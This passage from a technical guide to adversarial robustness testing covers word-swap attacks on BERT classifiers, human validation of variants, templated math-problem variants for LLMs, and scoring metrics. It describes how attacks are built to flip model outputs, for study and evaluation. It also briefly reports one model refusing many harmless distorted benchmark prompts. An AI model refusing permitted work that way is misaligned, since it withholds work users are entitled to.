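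The two similarity rules caused nearly all of this drop, and the word-similarity rule caused most of it. On Yelp reviews, the strict attack succeeded 5.3% of the time. Removing that rule raised the success rate to 74.6%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 5.8%.

The constraints can also affect which attack looks stronger. TextFooler had reported higher success rates than the genetic attack because its filters were more lenient. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints on short film reviews, the genetic search did slightly better. It succeeded 95.0% of the time under the loose constraints, compared with 91.1% for TextFooler, and 12.0% under the strict ones, compared with 10.6%.

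### The right word in the wrong sense

Many bad swaps come from taking synonyms from a dictionary without checking which sense of the word applies. Chiang and Lee give the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and WordNet lists one synonym for that sense, "commend". A travel agent who recommends staying at home is using the word in another sense, to push for something, which has the synonyms "urge" and "advocate". PWWS puts all three synonyms in one list, so it can turn the review into "I highly urge it", which sounds unnatural and no longer praises the film.

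Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news articles that PWWS had altered in attacks on a BERT classifier. Of the 26,600 replacement words, 20.2% were synonyms of the original word as the article used it, 75.4% were synonyms only of another sense of the word, and 3.8% were different forms of the same word, such as a verb in another tense.

Chiang and Lee are probably too strict in treating the 75.4% as invalid. They used a program to identify each word's sense in its sentence, and such programs make mistakes. WordNet also separates some senses so finely that a synonym for one will often fit where a closely related sense is meant.

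Human ratings still support the diagnosis. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers rated on a seven-point scale whether word swaps preserved meaning. They rated 100 of each attack's swaps as isolated word pairs and another 100 within a short stretch of text. PWWS's swaps averaged 3.83 as isolated pairs and 2.70 in context. The average for TextFooler, which doesn't use WordNet, fell much less, from 3.88 to 3.47.

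### Why automatic filters miss bad swaps

TextFooler's word embedding gives each word a single position, so the distance between "recommend" and "urge" is the same in a film review as in travel advice. Chiang and Lee measured how well a similarity threshold separates synonyms that fit the word's sense in context from other candidates, using a score that is 1.0 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for guessing. The score was 0.980 when the other candidates were antonyms, which this embedding is designed to place far from the original word, but 0.627 when they were synonyms of the word in a different sense.

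The score was 0.433 against other forms of the same word, which is worse than guessing, because these forms tend to be closer to the original word than its true synonyms are. Raising the threshold, as Morris and colleagues did, therefore favours changes of tense and number. In one of their examples, a review begins "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and changing "film" to "films" switched BERT's classification from negative to positive.

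Comparing whole passages doesn't reliably show whether a swapped word changes the answer. A sentence encoder reduces a passage to one list of numbers, which changes very little when most of the words stay the same. In Chiang and Lee's experiment, replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms.

Hauser and colleagues also found that TextFooler applies this filter by comparing each new version with the previous one rather than the original, so the text can drift a little at every step. When they kept the threshold but compared every version with the original, the attack success rate against BERT dropped from 85.0% to 25.0% on news articles and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews.

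Grammar checkers miss many grammatical errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text. This helps explain why the grammar rule made so little difference to the strict version of TextFooler, whose outputs often contained wrong verb forms. Grammar checkers also don't flag substitutions that change the meaning but remain grammatical, such as "a winter's day".

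### From bad swaps to bad variants

Most variants contain several swaps. Hauser and colleagues assumed that one bad swap spoils the whole variant and estimated the share of successful variants that preserve meaning as:

V = Σ *p*(*i*) × *q*^*i*

Here *p*(*i*) is the share of successful variants with *i* changed words, and *q* is the share of swaps that people accept. People gave 24% of TextFooler's swaps in context an average rating above 5, which stood for "somewhat agree". At that rate, a variant with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two swaps about 6%, and one with three about 1%. Averaging over the number of words changed in each successful variant gives an estimated valid share of about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. The paper therefore claims that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning.

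The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too high, because readers become less forgiving as changes accumulate. But assuming independence could also make the estimate far too low. Easy synonyms are more available in some texts than in others, so acceptable swaps may cluster in the same variants. If every variant's swaps were either all acceptable or all unacceptable, 24% of TextFooler's variants would be valid. The estimate also counts only variants that preserve meaning, which would exclude the review with the "neatest" film.

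### Asking people to answer again

A tester can check the answer itself by showing people the variant and asking them the question the model had to answer. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, did this with 378 people and nine attacks on models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Each person labelled five altered and five unaltered texts of up to 50 words, in random order, and never saw two versions of the same text. Later in the questionnaire, they compared other variants with their originals and rated how well the meaning was preserved, from 1 to 4.

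| Texts | Labelled correctly | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| Genetic attack (a faster version) | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 |

The paper emphasises that people gave 28% of the variants a different label from the original. But they also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 points. For TextFooler, the difference is only 2.9 points and not statistically significant. People thought TextFooler had damaged the meaning, yet they nearly always gave the same answer. For BAE, people gave the original label only 55.4% of the time, which is close to guessing when there are two possible labels. A model that gets such a text wrong has therefore done little worse than the readers.

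Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues also tested whether people could find better word swaps than programs. They trained 43 crowdworkers to alter film reviews one word at a time while watching the response of RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, and told them to keep the meaning and grammar intact. The crowdworkers changed RoBERTa's classification of 48.8% of 170 reviews, compared with 99.4% for TextFooler. Separate readers then judged the sentiment of the altered reviews. Among the reviews that changed the classification, 58% of those written by people kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's and 82% of BAE's.

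People therefore don't always write sound variants, especially when they are trying to make a model fail. The crowdworkers needed an average of 10.9 queries for each success that kept the sentiment, while TextFooler needed 515. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) later analyzed the same data and found that the crowdworkers chose more common replacements than any of the four programs. Their replacements were also closer in meaning to the original words than those of every program except the genetic attack.

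### AdvGLUE's human filter

In *Adversarial GLUE* (AdvGLUE), Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) had five trained crowdworkers answer each variant blind. They kept a variant only if at least four workers agreed on an answer and that answer matched the original key. They report that around 90% of the attacks' outputs either changed the meaning or misled the annotators.

Their breakdown shows that a program removed most of the 90% before any person saw them. For film reviews, averaged over five word-level attacks, the program removed 61.5% of the variants because they didn't fool all three of the models used to build the set, and another 16.0% because they changed more than 15% of the words. People saw the remaining 22.5% or so and rejected just over half. Across the five tasks, people rejected between 53% and 71% of what they saw. They rejected a much smaller share of the variants from TextBugger,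 an attack that makes typing errors. On film reviews, they rejected about 22% of its variants and 63% of TextFooler's.

Text length may partly explain the gap between that 63% and the 93% of TextFooler's variants that kept their sentiment in the comparison with human writers. AdvGLUE's film reviews are single sentences, where one word can determine the sentiment, while the other study used full reviews. The first filter is also more likely to keep faulty variants. If a swap makes a negative sentence positive, every competent model will answer "positive", and the program will count the variant as having fooled them all.

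The voting rule also rejects some good items. On MNLI, the largest of the tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, the qualified workers were right on 80.4% of unaltered examples. If their mistakes were independent and equally likely on every example, about a quarter of the unaltered examples would have failed to get four correct votes. AdvGLUE didn't put those examples through the same filter, so we can't tell exactly how much of the 71% rejection rate on MNLI was due to the attacks.

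Texts that pass the filter have reliable answers but aren't always good English. One published example changes "influenced your life the most" to "infected your life the most", and in another, an idea is "far smaller funny than the original".

### The failures that remain

Hauser and colleagues concluded that BERT is much more robust than research on attacks suggests, and Morris and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. But a 10% attack success rate with valid variants still means that, for one in ten questions the model answers correctly, there is a harmless rewording that it gets wrong. Hauser and colleagues say that a success rate of 10% to 20% with valid examples and a good analysis is worth more than 80% to 90% with nonsensical ones.

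Strict thresholds also reject good variants. Hauser and colleagues point out that people accepted some swaps with similarity scores well below the limits Morris and colleagues set. Some of the strict attack's successes also contained grammatical mistakes, so the true rate could be above or below the 5% to 15% range.

The models tested on AdvGLUE also failed on many variants that people had approved. DeBERTa, which wasn't used to build the set, averaged 92.7 on the ordinary GLUE tasks but 60.9 on AdvGLUE, and it scored 65.1 on TextFooler's swaps alone. Because people had confirmed the answers, faulty variants can't explain most of a gap that large. The figures don't show how often an ordinary synonym would mislead DeBERTa, though, because the variants were chosen for having fooled three similar models. DeBERTa is also long out of date.

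### When a language model writes and checks the wording

Researchers have used language models to write the replacements since at least 2023, when *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* appeared. Many testers now use one prompt to reword the whole question and another to check the result. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), the checking prompt is used to judge whether the two versions are interchangeable, ask and imply the same thing, and carry the same assumptions. This handles "recommend" and "urge" far better than a method that gives each word a single position, because the model uses the whole sentence.

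The best evidence on error rates is still the human check by Faghih and colleagues, in which people and the automatic filter agreed on 97.7% of the GSM8K pairs. The researchers didn't report how often their five annotators agreed with one another, so some of the mismatches may be human mistakes.

Even a small error rate matters when a model must solve every wording of a question to get credit. If 2.3% of GSM8K wordings were faulty, independently of one another, a question with seven wordings would have a 15% chance of including at least one faulty wording, and a question with ten would have a 21% chance. Not every faulty wording changes the answer, but faulty wordings could still account for a noticeable part of the 20% to 24% of questions on which the median model was inconsistent.

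Other checks found more errors. *perturber* chooses synonyms by their sense in context and uses Llama-3.3-70B as a judge. The judge accepted 74% of *perturber*'s word-level edits, which also include typing errors and confusable words, and 15% of edits meant to change the content. These rates come from only six original texts. The judge also accepted at least one doubtful edit, a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". It's hard to think of an ending that would make the two equivalent.

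In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), GPT-5.1 judged paraphrases of worked solutions, which are longer than most questions. It rated 98% as equivalent to the original in science, 93% in mathematics and 92% in logic. A model's judgments can't be treated as an error rate until people have checked the model, and the two models used as auditors in the GSM-NoOp replication disagreed badly about the same distractors. Using the same model to write and judge rewordings adds a further risk, because a misunderstanding that produces a bad rewording may also lead the model to approve it.

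*FormInv* (2026), which has 760 items that reword 103 mathematical theorems, checks rewordings more thoroughly when they are more likely to change the answer. For surface changes, the researchers used computer algebra where they could and checked a 20% sample by hand. An expert reviewed every item in which the rewording replaced a definition.

### A checking procedure

A language model can do the first pass of the first two steps below, but people should do the third.

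1. **Check the sense in context.** Show a reviewer the whole question with the swapped word marked, and ask whether the old and new words have the same sense there. In a word problem, solve the variant from scratch as well, which would expose "in two days" at once.

2. **Check the grammar.** Show the two versions side by side and ask whether the change added an error. Repair small slips, such as "a" before a vowel, and send the repaired version back to step 1.

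3. **Have people answer blind.** Use the same blind comparison with seed questions as for inserted sentences, with at least five people per item. Apply one voting rule to variants and seed questions alike, to find out how many sound questions the rule rejects.

4. **Discard items on which people also change their answer.** If readers of the seed question give the expected answer and readers of the variant give another one or can't agree, remove the variant. If readers of the seed question don't give the expected answer either, remove both, since the fault may lie in the original. Report how many variants each source of replacements lost.

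Some variants will fail the first step but pass the last, as the "neatest" review would. A tester can use them to test whether the model still gets the right verdict, but should leave them out of any result about synonyms.

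## Replacing names, numbers and sentences in reasoning problems

A person has to judge whether "urge" can stand in for "recommend", but a program can work out the new answer when someone changes the numbers in an arithmetic problem. Testers can therefore replace a problem's facts as well as its wording, and produce thousands of variants with correct keys. However, the variants may no longer be as easy as the seed question. The Jessica problem shows how much can change:

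| What changes | Edit | Answer key | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | "Jessica" becomes "Maria" | 24 | Find Claire's present age and add the difference |
| Values | "six" becomes "nine" | 27 | The same |
| Method | "six years older than" becomes "twice as old as" | 36 | Find Claire's present age and double it |

Only a surface change, such as a new name, purely tests invariance, because the correct answer stays the same. Changing the numbers requires new arithmetic, which may be harder, and changing the solution method creates a different problem.

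### Turning a problem into a template

A template is a problem with blanks, together with the values allowed in each blank, any conditions those values must meet, and a formula for the answer. Here is a small one:

- **Text:** A bus sets off with *n* people. One in every *k* of them gets off at the first stop, and *b* people get on. How many people are on the bus now?
- **Allowed values:** *n* from 20 to 40, *k* from 2 to 5, *b* from 1 to 9.
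- **Condition:** *n* is divisible by *k*.
- **Answer key:** *n* − *n*/*k* + *b*.

A draw of *n* = 30, *k* = 3 and *b* = 4 gives 30 − 10 + 4 = 24. If the tester forgets to require that *n* be divisible by *k*, the program can draw *n* = 32 instead, in which case 10⅔ people get off and the answer is 25⅓. Of the 84 possible pairs of *n* and *k*, 55 give a fractional number of people, so this omission would spoil about two thirds of the variants.

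The conditions on replacement numbers have to cover every quantity that a reader would work out along the way, not just ensure that the final answer is a whole number. Suppose a third of the original passengers get off at the first stop and a sixth of them at the second. With 32 passengers, the answer is 16, but 10⅔ people got off at the first stop.

*LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a template from GSM-Symbolic, a test set made at Apple. Someone peels a certain number of shrimps a minute and sautés a batch in a certain number of minutes, and the question is how long a larger total will take. If they peel 6 a minute and sauté 30 every 10 minutes, 90 shrimps take 15 minutes to peel and 30 to cook, or 45 in all. The template requires the total to be divisible by both the peeling rate and the batch size. Without the second condition, a generated problem could have 100 shrimps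 in batches of 30, which would take four batches to cook, but the formula would use three and a third.

Mirzadeh and colleagues checked that none of the original values remained in the text of their templates, that the original values met the conditions, and that the formula reproduced the original answer. After testing the models, they reviewed any question that fewer than two models had solved.

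### Rewriting the sentences by hand or by program

Patel and colleagues wrote the variants in SVAMP by hand. They chose 100 seed questions from a collection for pupils up to grade four, each needing only one operation, and made nine types of change.

| Group | Changes | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question sensitivity | Ask about another object, ask a different kind of question, or both | Usually changes |
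| Reasoning ability | Add relevant information, change information, or ask for a quantity that the original supplied | Usually changes |
| Structural invariance | Reorder objects, reorder phrases, or add irrelevant information | Stays the same |

SVAMP's list of variations includes adding irrelevant information, so part of the collection is an insertion test. In one example, Jack has 142 pencils and gives 31 to Dorothy, and the variant adds that Dorothy had 50.

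The writers could also combine changes, so SVAMP has no separate score for each type of change alone. Patel and colleagues reported how the best network's accuracy changed when they removed all the problems involving a given type. It scored 43.8% on the full set and 50.7% without the 281 problems containing irrelevant information, which implies about 26% on those 281. The same calculation gives about 74% on the 255 problems that ask for a previously known quantity. Patel and colleagues explain that most of these look almost exactly like problems in the training data. This 2021 network's accuracy seems to have depended more on how closely a variant resembled familiar problems than on how much it differed from its seed question.

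Kumar, Maheshwary and Pudi, in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Math Word Problem Solvers*, changed only the sentences and kept the numbers and the answer. One method puts the question first, asking for the total number of books before stating how many Tim and Mike have. The other uses a program to paraphrase each sentence, turning "Mike has 7 books" into "There are 7 books in Mike's possession". On one collection of arithmetic problems, the accuracy of the best of three small networks fell from 83.7% to 35.6% with the question first and to 25.5% with paraphrases.

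The paper treats paraphrasing as more effective than reordering, but the comparison is uneven because reordering produces only one variant per problem, while the paraphrasing method tries combinations of up to seven paraphrases per sentence until the network fails. A three-sentence problem can have 512 versions, counting the original sentences. Human judges found that about 86% of the variants still led to the same equation, and the researchers removed faulty ones by hand. Faults at that rate could explain only a small part of the drop.

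Word representations from BERT raised the same network's scores to 65.6% on reordered problems and 45.5% on paraphrases. Much of the original weakness probably came from training a small network from scratch, so the 2021 results are a poor guide to large language models.

### Names and numbers in GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic by drawing 50 questions from each of 100 templates, which gave them 50 versions of a 100-question test. They tested 25 models on these versions in 2024. They also tried changing only the names, including those of foods, places and currencies, and only the numbers.

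When only the names changed, models' average scores stayed close to their scores on the original questions. Changing the numbers generally lowered the averages further and made scores vary more between versions of the test, and changing both had the largest effect. As with GSM-NoOp, the researchers suspected that the models were matching patterns.

Changing names affects accuracy less than changing numbers does, but this is limited evidence of robustness, because a memorised answer is still right after a name change. New numbers make the memorised answer wrong, but they also change the arithmetic. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model that recites answers from one that understands the problems and sometimes miscalculates.

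### Chance, larger numbers or memorised answers

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov challenged the statistics in a post for ICLR Blogposts. Mirzadeh and colleagues had emphasised how much scores varied between versions of the test, with a gap of more than 12 points between Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Some variation is expected by chance. If a model has an independent 80% chance of solving each of 100 questions, the standard deviation of its score is:

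√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points

Across 50 versions, a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst scores would be ordinary. The observed gaps are smaller, probably because templates differ in difficulty. For example, a model that always solves 80 templates and never solves the other 20 scores 80 on every version.

The observed variation is therefore unsurprising, but it still means that models solve some versions of a templated problem and fail others. A solver unaffected by changes to names and numbers would get the same score on every version. The variation alone doesn't show whether the failures come from poor reasoning or poor arithmetic.

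Ivanova and colleagues also asked whether the average drop was real. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested whether the 50 scores differed from the score on the original questions, treating the original score as exact even though it comes from only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of the 100 right, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 80% to 93%. Its average on the variants, 82.1%, is within that range.

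Allowing for this uncertainty, Ivanova and colleagues found no significant change for 21 of the 25 models. Three did worse on the variants and one did better. Mirzadeh and colleagues later accepted that their results are not significant under these assumptions, though they disagreed with the assumptions.

Two of the four significant changes look like copying mistakes in the original table of scores. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have the same average and standard deviation on the variants, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original questions. The same is true of Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version, which scored 61% and 74%. Gemma-7b's apparent drop from 50% to 25.6% and Llama3-8b's apparent rise from 61% to 74.6% may come from comparing one model's original score with another's score on the variants. When Długosz and colleagues reran the open models, Gemma-7b's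 score did not change significantly.

There may still have been a drop. Ivanova and colleagues compared seven models at a time, one from each family, and found weak evidence of a general decline. The *p*-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest. They had no results for individual questions, so they couldn't compare each seed question with its own variants. Długosz and colleagues made that comparison, which helps explain why they found significant changes in 8 of 20 models.

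Larger numbers account for some of the remaining drop. One published template is based on a problem in which a child has 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls. The answer is 14 balls. The template picks a total between 100 and 500 and a number of balls between 85 and 200, so it can never reproduce the original problem.

Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models got simple additions wrong and used this to estimate the effect of the larger ranges. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance of getting all three operations right was 82.1% with the published ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original numbers, a difference of 4.5 points. The model's actual drop was similar, at 5.9 points. For Llama3-8B-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. Arithmetic errors could explain a drop the size of Phi-3.5-mini's, but the researchers used one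 template and fitted their estimates to bare sums, so the results don't show that arithmetic errors caused it.

Długosz and colleagues tested the explanation across the whole collection. They measured the size of a problem's numbers as:

γ = Σ log₁₀(*n*)

The sum covers every whole number written in digits. γ is about 5.1 for the original toy problem and about 7.7 for a version with 71 blocks, 55 animals, 40 rings and 300 toys in all. Accuracy fell significantly as γ rose in four of the eight models that had shown a change. There was no significant drop when the models wrote Python code and a computer did the calculation.

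The difference between original questions and variants also depended on the prompt. For five of the eight models, it was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats. Phi-2 still had trouble when the worked examples were reworded, but not when it wrote code, which suggests weak arithmetic. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. The three explanations are therefore compatible, and which one matters most depends on the model.

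### Newer models and harder draws

Changing names and numbers has a much smaller effect on a newer model. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on a sample of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic variants and their original questions. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the variants. Eighteen answers changed from right to wrong and five from wrong to right.

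If the pairs were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But the 1,000 variants came from 100 templates, so a few templates could have produced most of the flips.

Writing code didn't help. When Haiku wrote one Python program for each problem, its accuracy fell from 97.2% to 95.5%, as 31 answers changed from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. Python did the arithmetic, so miscalculation is unlikely to explain those errors.

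Ambiguous wording may have caused some of the errors on one template. Allan has 40 cannolis and twice as much corn, then buys 60 more cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". This could mean 40 fewer than the 60 he bought or the 100 he now has, giving totals of 200 and 240 respectively. Kutakh reports that Haiku solved the original almost every time but got 9 of 11 variants wrong when writing code. Kutakh attributes the errors to the translation into code, but the model may also have learned which interpretation the original answer requires. Any ambiguity in a template's seed question carries over to every variant.

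Random draws can also miss a model's weak spots. Mondorf and colleagues used templates to attack open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families. For each template, they recorded the model's internal activity during 200 correct solutions. Their program then refilled one blank at a time and kept the draws whose solutions produced the most unusual activity. This lowered accuracy by up to five times as much as random draws did.

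Unlike a word-swapping attack, this search can't succeed merely by changing the correct answer, because the template recomputes the answer key. It can still succeed by finding awkward numbers. In the examples the researchers read, moderately unusual activity usually accompanied small arithmetic errors, and very unusual activity usually accompanied badly flawed solutions.

### Changing the text but not the answer

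To test whether rewording a problem changes a model's answer, without introducing new arithmetic, a tester has to keep the quantities the same. In April 2026, Han, Rizk and Santosh tested 677 pairs of GSM8K questions this way for *Fragile Reasoning* (2026). In 341 pairs they replaced the characters' names, and in 336 they changed how the numbers were written, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars" or from "60%" to "60 percent". They counted only answers that changed from right to wrong.

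| Model | Names changed | Number format changed | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These rates are surprisingly high. The paper later gives 305 flips for Mistral-7B, which is 45.1% of all 677 pairs. The rates therefore appear to be shares of all the questions, including those the model originally got wrong. If so, Mistral-7B must have solved at least 63.1% of the original questions in the number-format group. That is more than the instruction-tuned versions released before and after this one scored on GSM8K in the GSM-Symbolic study (39.7% and 56.2%). Even if this version had solved 70% of the originals, it would have lost nine in ten of its correct answers because of changes like writing "dollars" instead of a dollar sign.

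Something other than reasoning may have contributed. For instance, the changed format may have led the models to write answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Han and colleagues don't report the accuracy on the original questions or the number of flips from wrong to right, so readers can't rule this out or work out how far accuracy fell. The name results don't necessarily contradict GSM-Symbolic, where new names had little effect on average scores, because flips in both directions can cancel out.

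Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, argue that changing a problem's numbers makes it impossible to tell errors in logic from errors in arithmetic. They instead distorted the text of AIME competition problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics, such as by reversing the word order, mixing in another problem line by line, or writing the text in a zigzag. The prompt explained how to undo each distortion. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 largely kept their accuracy, while some open models lost up to 54 points on average. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the prompts, which lowered its score but doesn't show that it couldn't solve the problems.

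This test keeps the answer the same but adds work, because the model has to decode the text before solving the problem. The researchers also limited each response to 32,000 tokens and counted any that reached the limit as wrong, so a model could understand the problem and still fail because decoding used too many tokens. Changing a name or a dollar sign is a cleaner test of invariance, provided the scoring is sound.

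### Edits that break the method

A model may also have learned a solution method so well that it applies the method to problems where it doesn't work. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection based on American high-school competitions. Twelve doctoral students wrote two slightly edited versions of each problem, one that the original method could still solve and one that it couldn't. Both edits changed the answer. Another annotator checked each new answer, and the researchers reviewed every case in which the answer from OpenAI's o1-mini differed from the answer key.

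| Model | Original | Same method | Method broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The two strongest models in the table did almost as well on edited questions that the original method could still solve as on the original questions. MetaMath-13B, an older model specialised in mathematics, did not, and its results are unusually good evidence of memorisation. After these edits, its accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on seed questions from MATH's training set but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on those from the test set. If the edits had only made the problems harder, both scores should have fallen. A tester who knows which seed questions a model may have trained on can make the same comparison with GSM8K.

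The larger drops in the last column are harder to interpret because the new problems are more difficult. In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they are sitting in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. The edited version puts the three in a random speaking order and requires the second speaker to be sitting next to both the first and the third. For three people in consecutive seats, only two of the six possible orders work, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated this as the original condition and answered 1/12.

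The researchers read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods. These are rough estimates from a small sample, but they imply that most of the errors had other causes. Showing a model the original problem and its solution sometimes made it perform worse, because it copied a method that no longer applied.

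Both kinds of edit change the correct answer, so a tester can also count how often a model's wrong answers match the original question's answer. A high count is much more direct evidence than a drop in accuracy that the model is answering the original question. The count doesn't show whether the model recited a memorized answer or misread the new condition as the old one, so the tester also has to read the model's working.

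## Scoring the results

A tester who has put every seed question and every variant to a model still has to decide what to count. One set of answers can produce a score of 70%, 20% or 60%. Suppose a small test has five seed questions with four variants each, and a model answers them like this:

| Seed question | Seed question solved? | Variants solved, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 4 |
| B | Yes | 3 |
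| C | Yes | 3 |
| D | Yes | 2 |
| E | No | 2 |

Let *a*ᵢ be 1 if the model solves seed question *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *v*ᵢⱼ be the corresponding value for variant *j* of that question. If *n* seed questions have *m* variants each, they form *nm* seed-variant pairs.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seed accuracy | Σ*a*ᵢ / *n* | 4/5 = 80% |
| Micro accuracy | Σ*v*ᵢⱼ / *nm* | 14/20 = 70% |
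| Macro accuracy | Seed questions with every variant solved / *n* | 1/5 = 20% |
| Normalised accuracy | Micro accuracy / seed accuracy | 70/80 = 87.5% |
| Relative performance drop | 1 − normalised accuracy | 12.5% |
| Share of pairs both solved | Σ*a*ᵢ*v*ᵢⱼ / *nm* | 12/20 = 60% |
| Flip rate | Pairs where *a*ᵢ and *v*ᵢⱼ differ / *nm* | 6/20 = 30% |
| Attack success rate | Solved seed questions with a failed variant / solved seed questions | 3/4 = 75% |

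The last row assumes an attacker who can try all four variants of each question. Shi and colleagues defined micro, macro and normalised accuracy for GSM-IC, and they also normalised macro accuracy in the same way. The relative drop and the share of pairs with both questions solved come from *GSM-PLUS* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a test with eight kinds of variant for each GSM8K question.

The share of pairs in which the model solved both questions can be used to work out how many answers flipped in each direction, which the drop in accuracy doesn't show. Subtracting it from seed accuracy gives the share of answers that went from right to wrong (80 − 60 = 20% in the small test), and subtracting it from micro accuracy gives the share that went from wrong to right (70 − 60 = 10%). On GSM-PLUS, GPT-4 scored 93.25% on the seed questions and 85.58% on the variants, and solved both in 81.54%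 of pairs. So 11.7% of pairs flipped from right to wrong and 4.0% flipped the other way, which together is about twice the 7.7-point drop in accuracy.

The same arithmetic can expose a reporting error. The human solvers in that paper got 96.77% of seed questions and 98.75% of variants right, so they must have solved both questions in at least 95.5% of pairs. The paper reports 92.11%, which means the three figures can't all describe the same pairs.

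Relative drops and drops in points can rank models in opposite orders. LLaMA-2-7B, a weak model from 2023, fell from 13.42% to 8.12% on the same test. It lost fewer points than GPT-4, but its relative drop was 39.5%, compared with GPT-4's 8.2%. Readers need the seed accuracy to interpret either figure. They also need to know the denominator of a flip rate. The small test has four flips from right to wrong, which is 20% of all pairs but 25% of the pairs whose seed question the model solved.

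### How macro accuracy depends on the number of variants

Under macro accuracy, each extra variant is another chance to lose credit for a question. If micro accuracy is 90%, macro accuracy can take very different values:

| Variants per question | Lowest possible | If errors are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 35% | 90% |
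| 20 | 0% | 12% | 90% |
| 40 | 0% | 1.5% | 90% |

With ten variants, macro accuracy is 90% if the model fails every variant of a tenth of the questions and none of the rest, and 0% if it fails exactly one variant of every question. The middle column is calculated as if each variant independently had a 10% chance of an error, which for ten variants gives 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

With chain-of-thought prompting, code-davinci-002 solved 72.4% of GSM-IC's 4,000 variants (its micro accuracy), but it solved every variant of only six of the 100 seed questions, for a macro accuracy of 6.0%. Each seed question has about 40 variants. If errors were independent, a model with a 95% chance of solving each variant would solve all 40 only 13% of the time, so even a fairly accurate model can have a low macro accuracy. With a 72.4% chance per variant, it would solve all 40 about two times in a million (0.724⁴⁰).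 Code-davinci-002's macro accuracy is far higher than that, so its errors must have been concentrated on some questions.

Shi and colleagues also report macro accuracy separately for each type of distractor, with 10.2% for on-topic sentences and 33.0% for off-topic ones. Both figures are higher than the 6.0% for all distractors together, which is possible only because each type includes fewer variants per question. Micro and macro accuracy can also rank methods differently. With text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model from 2022, a prompt that splits each problem into smaller ones scored higher than chain-of-thought prompting on micro accuracy (76.3% to 68.4%) but lower on macro accuracy (5.0% to 9.0%).

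The same caution applies to any measure that requires agreement across all versions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models' answers became less consistent as the number of paraphrases rose from none to five, and treats this as a sign of growing confusion. But the measure could only fall or stay level as paraphrases were added, because once a model has given two different answers to a question, no further paraphrase can make it consistent.

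Testers can compare tests with different numbers of variants by calculating macro accuracy for a fixed number *k* of variants per question. If a question has *m* variants and the model solves *c* of them, the chance that it solves all of *k* variants drawn at random is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If the model solves 36 of 40 variants, this chance is 57% for *k* = 5, whereas the question's score under ordinary macro accuracy is zero. The average over all questions is comparable to ordinary macro accuracy on a test with only five variants per question.

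### Why an attack's success rate is not an average

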